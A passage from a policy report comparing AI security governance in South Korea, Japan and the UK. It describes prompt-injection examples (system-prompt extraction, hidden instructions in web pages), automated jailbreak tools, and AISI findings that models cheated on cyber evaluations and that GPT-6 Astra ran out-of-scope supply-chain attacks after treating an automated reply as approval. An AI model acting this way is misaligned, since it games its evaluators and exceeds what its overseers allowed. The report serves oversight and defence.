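About 15% of the reports were therefore valid. For comparison, the roadmap cites the US Defense Department's first such programme in 2016, when 1,410 researchers submitted 1,189 reports in 24 days and 138 (about 12%) were valid. The two programmes covered different systems and lasted for different periods, so these rates don't show which researchers were better. In both, staff had to read roughly seven to nine reports for each real flaw. A large company probably has enough staff to do this, while a small one with no security team may not.

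The government concluded that organisations can find and repair flaws in this way while keeping a service running. The results support that conclusion for the 15 organisations that volunteered, but do not show whether they will suffer fewer breaches. The total of 202 flaws also counts trivial ones alongside any that could have exposed millions of customers. A fairer test would compare serious breaches at participating companies and similar non-participating ones over several years.

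By early December 2026 the first stage was essentially complete, but the main legal problem remained. The government plans to introduce a permanent scheme from 2027 and is still working out the legal protection and the method of publication. Of 52 participants who answered a survey, 81% wanted permission to search under fixed rules without separate consent each time, and respondents also worried about prosecution. The respondents were a small share of the 698 participants, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but Article 48 gives the worry about prosecution a clear basis.

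The pilot relied on a provisional official interpretation that researchers who followed a company's guidelines had permission to enter its systems. At a committee seminar in June, the lawyer Jung Seok-yoon called for the conditions and the exemption to be written into law, according to 동아일보's *해킹 취약점 제보에 2천만원?* (2026).

Others at the seminar objected that the pilot's prizes were too small. They totalled about 20 million won (roughly $13,000), while Apple pays up to $2 million for a sophisticated attack route. Koo Dong-eon of the security company Logpresso asked what hackers would choose if criminals paid far more than an official scheme with tedious procedures. The pilot still attracted hundreds of people, but the small prizes may have kept away the few researchers able to find the most valuable flaws.

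Kim Jin-su, who heads the information security industry association, said that most small companies lacked the staff and budget to check many reports and fix the flaws. Kim Kyung-hoon of the internet company Kakao feared that the market would mistake a company that disclosed many flaws for a careless one, and asked for clear rules for settling disputes between companies and researchers. KISA replied that the government would create the legal basis and support small companies, but it saw itself as a coordinator between companies and researchers, which left open who would pay for larger rewards.

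Since 1 October 2026, the government has also been able to investigate a serious breach without waiting for the company to report it. A committee of 13 specialists first decides whether the evidence is clear enough, or the likely harm to the public great enough, to justify an investigation, according to 머니투데이's *AI 사이버 공격 막을 'K-어벤져스' 모았다…과기정통부, 침해사고 조사위 출범* (2026). This gives companies less incentive to hide attacks.

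### Security at every stage

Disclosure finds flaws in systems already running. At its first-anniversary event on 8 September 2026, the committee announced that it would also make security a basic principle at every stage of an AI model's life, from development to operation (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*).

Lee Won-tae, chair of the committee's special committee on security, had explained the need for it nine days earlier. Government projects were spreading AI through the public sector, which Lee warned was dangerous without a common security standard, according to *공공AX 확산, 공통 보안기준 없으면 위험* (방, 2026). Lee wanted security built in from the design stage. Without a common standard, one ministry might test an AI assistant against prompt injection while another tested the same product only for correct answers.

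Lee's special committee is to write a K-AI cybersecurity framework, which could supply that standard. According to the September announcement, the framework will be based on international interoperability and broad compatibility. These aims are reasonable for a country that sells technology abroad, because a Korean company would not want to repeat every test for each market. But they concern how the framework fits with other rules and do not specify what it will require. It could become a voluntary checklist, a condition of public procurement or part of the certification system, and each would have a very different effect.

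In November the committee also set up a team on cyber resilience, meaning the ability to limit an attack and recover from it. As with much of the action plan, the team's work begins with further planning. ZDNet Korea reported that it is to produce a strategy by the end of March 2027 and a roadmap for 2027 and 2028.

### The October seminar on slowing down

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies publicly warned that AI might outgrow human control, which revived calls to slow development. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, replied that a leading country could adjust its speed, but a country still catching up was in a completely different position. Dünya's *Yapay zekâya fren çağrılarına Güney Kore'den yanıt*, a Turkish newspaper report based on the Yonhap news agency, adds that Bae urged caution about unlimited acceleration.

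The committee took much the same position at a seminar it held on 1 October. It proposed to keep developing frontier models while strengthening verification and control even faster, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's full-time vice-chair, accepted that the risks had grown but said South Korea needed safe frontier capability to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

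Seo Hyo-bin (2026) describes the speakers' views more fully in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*. Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the AI developer Upstage, argued that a slowdown in South Korea alone would make its gap with the American companies permanent and deepen its dependence on them. Kim wanted the country to first acquire AI that can improve itself, and only then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with other countries. Lee Han-ul of the AI security company AIM Intelligence instead stressed that South Korea needs its own ability to evaluate and control models, as well as international cooperation.

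The case against South Korea slowing AI development alone is fairly strong. Its private investment in AI was less than 1% of America's in 2025, so a Korean pause would barely affect the most capable models, and Korean banks and hospitals would still face attacks from people using those models. But Kim's order of events is hard to defend on safety grounds. A model that improves itself is among the systems most likely to advance faster than its tests, so the tests need to exist before the model is built. Kim also runs a company that a slowdown would hurt.

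The committee's position avoids this problem if verification improves faster than capability. Whether it does would be easier to judge with a measure such as the share of Korean frontier models that an independent body tests before release, or the time a developer takes to fix a serious failure. The seminar also left open what happens when a Korean model fails a test. Somebody would have to delay its release, which would be a slowdown for that model even if national policy rejects slowing down.

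South Korea has some capacity to test AI. Its AI Safety Institute has worked with Singapore to evaluate agents on tasks such as payments and writing. It also built a social network for agents and ran attacks on five models there. The columnist Ha Min-hoe reports in *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택* that the institute found no collective behaviour among the agents, but did find attempts to extract sensitive information. Ha Min-hoe agrees that South Korea should not stop just because the leaders are discussing a slowdown, and sees an opening for it in verifying and controlling agents, where no country yet leads.

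### Which systems, and which incidents?

Choi Dae-sun, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, told the October seminar that the existing legal categories do not fit frontier AI well. A system counts as high-impact AI based on where it is used, and as advanced AI based mainly on computing power. A general-purpose model can move from one use to another, and its abilities are difficult to predict. A company might therefore know how much computing power it had used but not which risks it had to control.

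Ha Min-hoe criticises the Act for requiring incident reports only for very large models, which leaves out most of the agents that people use. An agent built on a smaller model could make unauthorised payments for thousands of customers, and the Act would not require a report. Ha would extend reporting to agents and let companies report near misses without fear of punishment, as airlines do. Ha also wants public buyers to insist on agents that have passed a safety check, which would apply test results directly to procurement.

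In *AI 속도전, 이제는 검증 경쟁이다*, a column in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, Min Na-ri (2026) argues that South Korea has a law and a testing institute but still has to make them work. Min lists what the government must decide: how much access outside bodies get to a model, what counts as an incident, when a company must report it, and what liability follows a broken safety promise. In June the institute agreed with OpenAI to share evaluation methods for high-risk areas and to develop tests suited to the Korean language and society. Shared methods are useful but do not by themselves give the institute access to models before release, which even the more experienced British institute has not always had.

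On 6 November, the committee approved a framework for AI legislation, the government's closest response to complaints about unclear law. Members of the current parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. 박 (2026) reports in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that ministries should now consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. The framework also aims to make the rules more predictable for businesses and to allow an immediate response when AI causes harm.

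This should reduce the risk that two laws define the same system differently. It does not define an incident or extend the reporting duty to agents. An amendment to the Basic Act could do both and would be consistent with the committee's preferred approach.

Responsibility for cybersecurity as a whole is also unsettled. The government wants to create a "cybersecurity czar", but experts at a round table in November preferred to give real powers to the existing National Security Office, according to 전자신문's *보안 전문가들 “'차르' 신설보다 실권 강화…산업육성도 챙겨야”* (2026). Some also asked for a body to promote the security industry, whose trade association had helped to organise the discussion. Strengthening the office is more relevant to the gaps in the action plan, because the science ministry, the NIS and the privacy regulator share many of the plan's security tasks and somebody needs the authority to act when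 one of them falls behind.

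## Japan's technical guidelines and AI Safety Institute

South Korea built its programme on a statute that places duties on companies. Japan also has an AI law but leaves security mostly to voluntary guidance. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sets out the technical detail for large language models in a guideline. A subcommittee of experts produced the draft, *AIセキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (2025), in December 2025. The ministry consulted the public from 26 December to 29 January and published the final text on 27 March 2026, according to its *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026). This met a deadline that the cabinet had set the previous June.

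### Attacks through the prompt

The guideline, *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), deals with attacks on AI systems, not attacks carried out with them. The ministry aims to prevent anyone from manipulating a system into leaking confidential information, behaving in unintended ways or shutting down. The guideline covers language models and the systems built on them, but not AI agents. It is written for developers, who make the models, and providers, who build them into services.

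Most of the text concerns two kinds of attack that need little more than a prompt. The first is prompt injection, which can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile instruction. For example, a chatbot that refuses to reveal its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) might disclose it when asked to sort the prompt's words by part of speech. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material that the model will read, such as a web page with concealed text telling any fact-checking AI to conclude that the page is true. The second kind is denial of service, in which prompts that need enormous amounts of processing slow a service down, stop it or increase its owner's costs.

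The ministry gives less space to data poisoning, the release of tampered models for others to build on, and model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model repeatedly to build a similar one. These attacks require preparation or persistent access. The table shows the measures the ministry recommends against the two main kinds of attack.

| Measure | Who | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Denial of service |
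|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to follow safety standards and to rank instructions by priority | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write restrictions into the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check users' prompts | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check outside material that the model reads | Provider | | Yes | |
| Check the model's output | Provider | Yes | Yes | |
| Limit what the system can reach and do | Provider | Yes | Yes | |

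A defence may exist even where a cell is empty, because the ministry also recommends ordinary security measures, such as audit logs and limits on how many requests a user can send.

Five of the six measures are for providers because much of the risk depends on what they connect the model to. In the first of the ministry's two examples, a company chatbot searches internal files and an employee tries to extract documents they have no right to see, so the provider should match access to each user's role. In the second, a public chatbot looks up information on the internet, so the main defences are training, the system prompt and checks on inputs and outputs. The second example does not include permission limits, but a company would need them if its public chatbot could change bookings or issue refunds.

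The ministry expects companies to combine measures, in line with the barrier model. In the guideline's supplement, it notes that a language model used as a filter can make mistakes and suggests using other methods alongside it.

Some of the guideline's advice is easy to check. For example, the ministry advises against writing passwords into the system prompt, and an auditor can see whether one is there. But the guideline does not specify what share of attacks a filter should block, so an auditor could confirm that a filter exists but not whether it is good enough.

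### What the ministry changed, and what it refused

The consultation drew 52 submissions, 14 from organisations and 38 from individuals. The ministry split them into more than 110 comments and answered almost all in *提出された意見及びその意見に対する総務省の考え方* (2026). The ministry was fairly willing to add explanations, but not to set a minimum standard or assign responsibility.

A comment from PwC Consulting led to one of the clearest changes. The draft told companies to rank threats by likely harm and probability. PwC pointed out that providers can estimate harm from the money or number of users at stake, but have trouble judging probability. The ministry added that companies should consider whether the system has outside connections and who uses it. This is a small improvement, but it gives a hospital a reason to treat a public chatbot differently from one that only its staff can use.

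Fujitsu and Salesforce asked the ministry to mention poisoning of the documents that a chatbot searches, as well as of its training data. Fujitsu described how an attacker can fill a malicious document with keywords so that it always ranks near the top of the results. The ministry acknowledged this type of poisoning in a one-sentence footnote but left out the method. Cisco asked for a requirement that providers keep testing their own defences, and the ministry added a note that red-teaming can show whether defences work.

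The ministry refused requests to cover AI agents, and the final text excludes them. Cisco called the exclusion a contradiction, because the ministry's own introduction describes agents' growing autonomy as a source of new threats. Fujitsu wrote that companies and local governments were adopting agents rapidly, and asked the ministry to include at least a few points to watch. The ministry replied that the technology was changing too fast for it to settle on specific threats and measures, and that it would follow developments and respond as necessary.

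This reason is weak. TC260's appendix on agents, published in China six months later, shows that a standards body can give useful advice while the technology is still changing. The Japanese guideline already includes some of that advice, recommending that providers give the software that connects a model to other tools only the permissions it needs. The ministry distinguishes this software, which follows a predefined plan, from an agent, which decides for itself how to reach a goal. The definitions are clear, but a provider can turn one into the other with an update.

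The Japan Association of New Economy's *Submission of Comments on the MIC's Draft "Guidelines on Technical Measures for Ensuring AI Security"* (2026) asked for regular updates and early guidance on new technologies. The ministry again promised action "as necessary", and the final text sets no date for a revision. The security company MOTEX wanted providers to review their defences whenever any part of a system changed, including the filters and the user interface. The ministry kept its wording because, it said, no single schedule would suit every system. But MOTEX had proposed tying reviews to changes rather than to a schedule, which works both for systems that change often and for those that rarely do.

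NACS, an association of consumer advisers, made the most basic request. In *「AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン（案）」に関する意見* (2026), it asked for minimum measures that every developer and provider must take, and that the government might later make compulsory. It also objected that the draft did not specify the level of protection needed for each size and type of business, and wanted stricter requirements for government services, healthcare and finance. The ministry said it would consider this in future policy but did not change the draft. Rakuten wanted the draft to describe checks on the reliability of training data as "indispensable" instead of saying they "may be important". The ministry replied that this depended on a system's purpose.

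Amazon Web Services and Fujitsu asked for a clearer division of responsibility between developers, providers and users. The ministry answered that the guideline was meant to help each organisation choose reasonable measures, not to settle who is responsible for a threat. That is a legitimate purpose for voluntary advice, but it means that a developer and a provider can each follow the guideline and still disagree about who should have stopped an attack.

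Many illustrators add digital noise to their pictures so that AI models cannot learn from them, and they feared that the ministry's definition of data poisoning would class them as attackers. At least a dozen individuals raised this concern, which the companies had not, and asked for an explicit exception. The ministry replied that it was describing attacks in general and not ruling on particular acts, and left the definition unchanged.

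The guideline offers companies one legal incentive. Japanese law protects a trade secret only if its owner has managed it as a secret. According to the guideline, a company can probably meet this condition, even after a leak, if it manages its data properly and uses an AI system with the recommended defences. Toshiba asked whether legal protection therefore required the defences. The ministry said it did not, and that using them was only one factor that could support a claim. The ministry did not add this to the guideline, so a company that reads only the guideline may overestimate its protection.

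### The AI Safety Institute's tests and standards

The ministry refers readers to Japan's AI Safety Institute for testing. The government set up the institute in February 2024 to develop ways of evaluating AI safety. It connects the Cabinet Office with 12 other ministries and agencies and five technical bodies. The institute's *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) puts its staff at about 30, compared with about 200 at the British institute.

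Japan's AI Safety Institute has put much of its work into making AI evaluation easier for companies. In March 2025 it revised its guide on what to examine in an AI system, and added detailed steps and results from a prototype trial to its guide on red-teaming. Companies still needed expertise to turn the guides into test questions, so in September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool, with its source code and data, that companies can run as it is or adapt to their own products.

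The National Institute of Informatics, a partner of the AI Safety Institute, made an online game in which players try to trick a language model. It has collected about 58,000 attempts, of which 8,911 succeeded, and researchers can use the results to help build tests for prompt injection. Another partner, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), has developed WISDOM-AR, a system that writes its own prompts to get past a model's safeguards and then rates how harmful the answers are. According to Tin Tức's *Nhật Bản thử nghiệm giới hạn an toàn của AI tạo sinh*, the system covers more than 30 subjects, and in one trial it got a model to describe the materials and method for making a bomb. Before the end of March 2027, NICT plans to try the system at companies that use AI.

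The institute's work on standards addresses a problem ENISA also identified, that an assessment becomes outdated when the product changes. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's deputy director, explains in マイナビニュース's *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026) that a car or computer may pass a safety check and then receive software updates for years. The institute is therefore studying "joint certification", which would combine a test of the product with an audit of how the company manages later changes. This would suit AI well, because providers often replace the model behind a service. So far the work has consisted of research, an expert committee and discussions with European standards bodies, and the annual report mentions no certified products.

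The institute also led the drafting of two Japanese standards, JIS Q 42005 on assessing the impact of AI systems and JIS Q 42006 on the bodies that audit AI management. Its staff hold posts in the Japanese committees that deal with international AI standards. Its first publication compared Japan's general guidelines for AI businesses with the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Such comparisons can save companies that sell in both countries from doing the same work twice.

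### Does anyone use the guides?

The institute reports that more than 30 organisations have joined its working group on industrial use, which has subgroups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. Each subgroup chooses a use of AI and tries out an evaluation. The institute also reports that about ten companies have compared the evaluation tool with their own needs since October 2025, and that about 100 people attended a public meeting on the tool in February 2026. The companies' first year of work produced information for specific proposals to improve the tool, with the proposals themselves due from April 2026 onwards.

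These figures show interest in the guides, but not how many companies have tested a product with them. The annual report does not give the number of downloads or completed evaluations, or an example of a company that delayed or changed a product because of an evaluation result. Hiramoto says other countries regard the institute as a very hard-working team, given its size and number of publications. This may well be true, but the number of publications does not show whether companies use the guides.

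The ministry's guideline provides better evidence. The subcommittee used the institute's catalogue of known attacks as reference material at its first meeting, and the final guideline recommends the evaluation tool and both guides. During the consultation, Rakuten and the Japan Association of New Economy cited the catalogue when they asked why the ministry had covered fewer attacks and used different names for some of them. So officials and at least some companies read the institute's work closely enough to notice inconsistencies, although the two comments were almost identical and may come from a single reader.

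Advice could affect decisions more directly through public procurement. The ministry suggests that government buyers read its guideline alongside the Digital Agency's rules for buying and using generative AI. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (March 2026) proposed changes to the checklists that officials use for purchases and contracts. If those checklists included test results from the institute's tool, a supplier with a poor result could lose a sale.

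The institute's own ability to test models is less developed. In its annual report, it planned to start full-scale work on a third-party evaluation system and then use it to examine how people might misuse frontier models. It had signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but still wrote that Japan needed to look for ways to work with companies on evaluations, as Britain and the United States do. Public-sector pay makes it hard to recruit specialists. The institute also describes itself as a virtual organisation whose many members have different rules for handling information, which slows it down. It has gained some experience through joint tests with other countries. In October 2026 it held its first technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart, which 30 people attended (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*).

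### A law without penalties

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025 and in full effect since 1 September that year, supports this work mainly through planning. It created a strategy headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, and requires a national Basic Plan for AI. The first plan, from December 2025, called for the government to roughly double the institute's staff immediately and to evaluate AI models. The government drafted a revision six months later. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that officials had Claude Mythos and similar models in mind when they warned of growing cyberattacks and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers.

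The law gives the government few powers over companies. Under Article 16, the government must gather information, analyse cases in which improper use or development of AI has violated people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or similar measures. The institute plans to provide technical help with these investigations, for example on deepfakes. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are expected to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) explains, so a company could not be fined under this law for ignoring the ministry's guideline.

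The government is now reconsidering this approach. At the first meeting of a Cabinet Office working group, on 28 October 2026, one member said voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others. Another questioned whether the government could ask for a report before any harm occurred, since the article refers to violations that have already happened. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, where officials would want to learn about a dangerous capability before anyone used it.

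On 11 November officials presented the working group with a draft outline of a possible revised law. Companies whose AI exceeds a certain performance level would have to take safety measures against specified risks and report to the government. The government could recommend changes and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties. The group also heard from six companies, including NTT, Sakana AI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

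The draft does not set the performance threshold. It could be based on the computing used in training, but members expected that amount to fall over time and said the law would also need to consider what a model can do. That would require reliable capability tests, and the group is still discussing what role the institute should have. Members also warned that if Japan could not enforce the rules against foreign companies, the burden would fall mainly on domestic ones.

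Even if parliament adopts these proposals, most of the ministry's guideline would probably remain voluntary. Officials want new legal duties only for high-performance models that pose specified risks, and would leave everything else to existing laws and guidelines. A developer of a frontier model might have to show that it had guarded against cyberattacks or biological weapons. A shop whose chatbot leaked customer records through prompt injection would still have no duty under the AI law to install a filter.

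## The United Kingdom and Australia: testing bodies without a general AI law

Unlike Japan, which has an AI law without penalties, the United Kingdom and Australia have no general AI law. Each has a public body that tests frontier models and otherwise relies on older laws in areas such as data protection, consumer rights and medical devices. After AI agents from leading American companies broke into outside systems in 2026, a committee of British MPs and the Australian government both proposed binding duties for developers, but neither parliament had passed any by early December.

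### What the British institute tests

AISI tests whether a model can hack, help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or change people's opinions. It also attacks models' safeguards to see how long they hold. Finally, it checks what models do without being asked, such as sabotaging safety research or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run them.

DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British science and technology department, summarises the first two years of results. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. Safeguards also improved, as the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The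 testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

These scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model may have passed a test only by finding a shortcut. AISI also found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so some failures may only reflect the limit that testers set.

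AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This funding does not solve every staffing problem. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures in the British public sector can cause frustration. Slow and restrictive security clearance can also prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. Wallich also warned that evaluations tend to lag behind deployment, and that some risks appear only once companies and public agencies use a system.

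### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

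Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, a newsletter published the same day, described the change mainly as an attempt to please the new Trump administration. It also argued that dropping AI ethics would help the institute concentrate on catastrophic risks. The institute had removed "unequal outcomes" from its website and changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience".

The government insisted that the institute's work would not change, and for the most extreme risks it largely did not. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* included the loss of human control among the institute's subjects, and the institute has since published many tests of models that act against their instructions. The practical effect was to settle what the institute would leave to others. If a recruitment tool discriminates against women, for example, the victims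 have to rely on existing equality law and its regulator.

### Access by agreement

AISI has never had a legal right to examine a model. Developers agreed at an international summit in November 2023 to let it test models before release, but some did not. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any developers that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies AI and society, criticised voluntary access the same year, arguing that a tester who needs the company's consent cannot insist on seeing the models that matter most.

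The government at first seemed to agree. In January 2025 it accepted that Britain needed AI legislation, and promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to give the institute a basis in statute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Even then, it said the statute was meant to strengthen voluntary collaboration. A few weeks later Kyle told The Times that the voluntary testing agreements would become mandatory. None of this had become law by September 2026, when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that there was still no government AI bill, even after a change of prime minister.

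Ministers had some reason to think that voluntary cooperation was enough. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release. He would consider compulsory testing if circumstances changed, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Reports followed that the White House had asked American companies to hold back their next models. Narayan lobbied against the restriction, and by 12 October it had been reversed (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*). AISI was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

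In December 2026, the institute has good access in practice but no power to demand it. A British law would have only partly helped. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in the United Kingdom, but it could not cancel a request from Washington. A company caught between the two governments might have released its model later in Britain, or not at all. The law would still have given the company a commercial reason to side with Britain, which the voluntary agreement did not.

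AISI's informal position also makes it harder for Parliament to check the institute. In July 2026, the House of Commons business committee asked to meet the institute's staff for an inquiry into AI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, committee chair Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs were away.

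### Zero Energy: what happened to one result

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators work from a dedicated computer, and security software runs on the machines. It has no route planted for the attacker to find, unlike AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", which was also weakly defended. The American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cybersecurity, helped review its defences.

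Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details. Its only instruction was to take control of the research systems by recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of their main administrator account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the successful models formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

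| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. These scores are unlikely to be due to luck, since a model that solved the range three times out of four would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in all twelve of twelve independent runs.

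The scores' implications for real companies are less clear. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, as it usually does when measuring ability. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one standard Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur stresses the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it. Zero Energy therefore provides strong evidence about what these models can do after an initial breach, but weak evidence about whether they can achieve one. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting points.

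On the other hand, AISI believes the models can probably do more than the test showed, since a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve the results. Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, repaired a safeguard or changed the terms of access because of AISI's findings, though AISI may have shared them privately before the release. OpenAI released the model about two weeks before AISI published, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. In response to the findings, the company said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public one has stricter protections and extra vetting for users who want more cyber functions.

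The government reacted faster. AISI showed the findings to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he warned MPs on 30 November that AI could outpace human control. When the results were published, the NCSC told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and that they should disconnect any system that does not need the internet from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that they should deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and take offline any old system that they cannot patch or monitor. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, admitted that the advice was more urgent but not new.

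This counts as application of results because a test changed the government's advice. The effect depends on thousands of organisations, most of which can ignore that advice. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, organisations may have only until some time between January and April 2027 before anyone can download a model that matches GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and remove its safeguards.

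AISI found a similar outcome in an earlier test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. The model completed a simulated supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

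AISI ran this test before Astra's release but published the results more than three weeks afterwards, so a customer deciding in early September whether to give Astra access to its software could not have read them. AISI noted that OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block such attacks, and that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

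Some findings do reach developers in time. The UK government says that companies use AISI's results to strengthen their safeguards, and the 40-fold rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak is consistent with that. But companies also test their own models and have their own reasons to stop jailbreaks, so the figure does not show how much of the improvement is due to AISI.

### What Britain can require in late 2026

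Existing regulators have some power over AI developers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. But its powers concern personal data, and an agent can do a lot of damage without accessing any personal data.

In October 2026 Narayan announced that ministers would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that staff at internal hacking events had already used it to find more than 400 software flaws, and that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This is "application" in the sense of using AI for defence, and it makes government networks safer without requiring anything of the companies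 that build the models.

Narayan's plans for those companies were much vaguer. The government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack. Her criticism is accurate and close to what the institute had argued two years earlier.

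The government's budget gave the technical layer another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But on 30 November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister only "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He also hopes for an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies.

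The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament is still considering, would impose legal duties mainly on the organisations that attackers target. Providers of essential services such as health, energy and water would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the bill would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers. It does not yet cover government services, although in November an attack carried out with AI tools forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take benefit services offline for days. The government has promised only to review whether the bill should cover government services.

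In November the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade proposed a more complete system. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found, including the lack of legal power to access models, verify developers' claims or stop an unsafe release. The MPs want ministers to decide what risks are acceptable, AISI to supply the evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

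Engineers at an AI company may speak more openly if the tester is separate from the regulator, because they would be talking to scientists who cannot fine them. The voluntary system has the same advantage. The drawback of separation is that the regulator would have to rely on another body's judgement about a model, perhaps within days. The MPs' plan would reduce that problem by requiring developers to prove their own safety claims and have their systems reassessed after any major change.

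### Australia's plan and the "single dot point"

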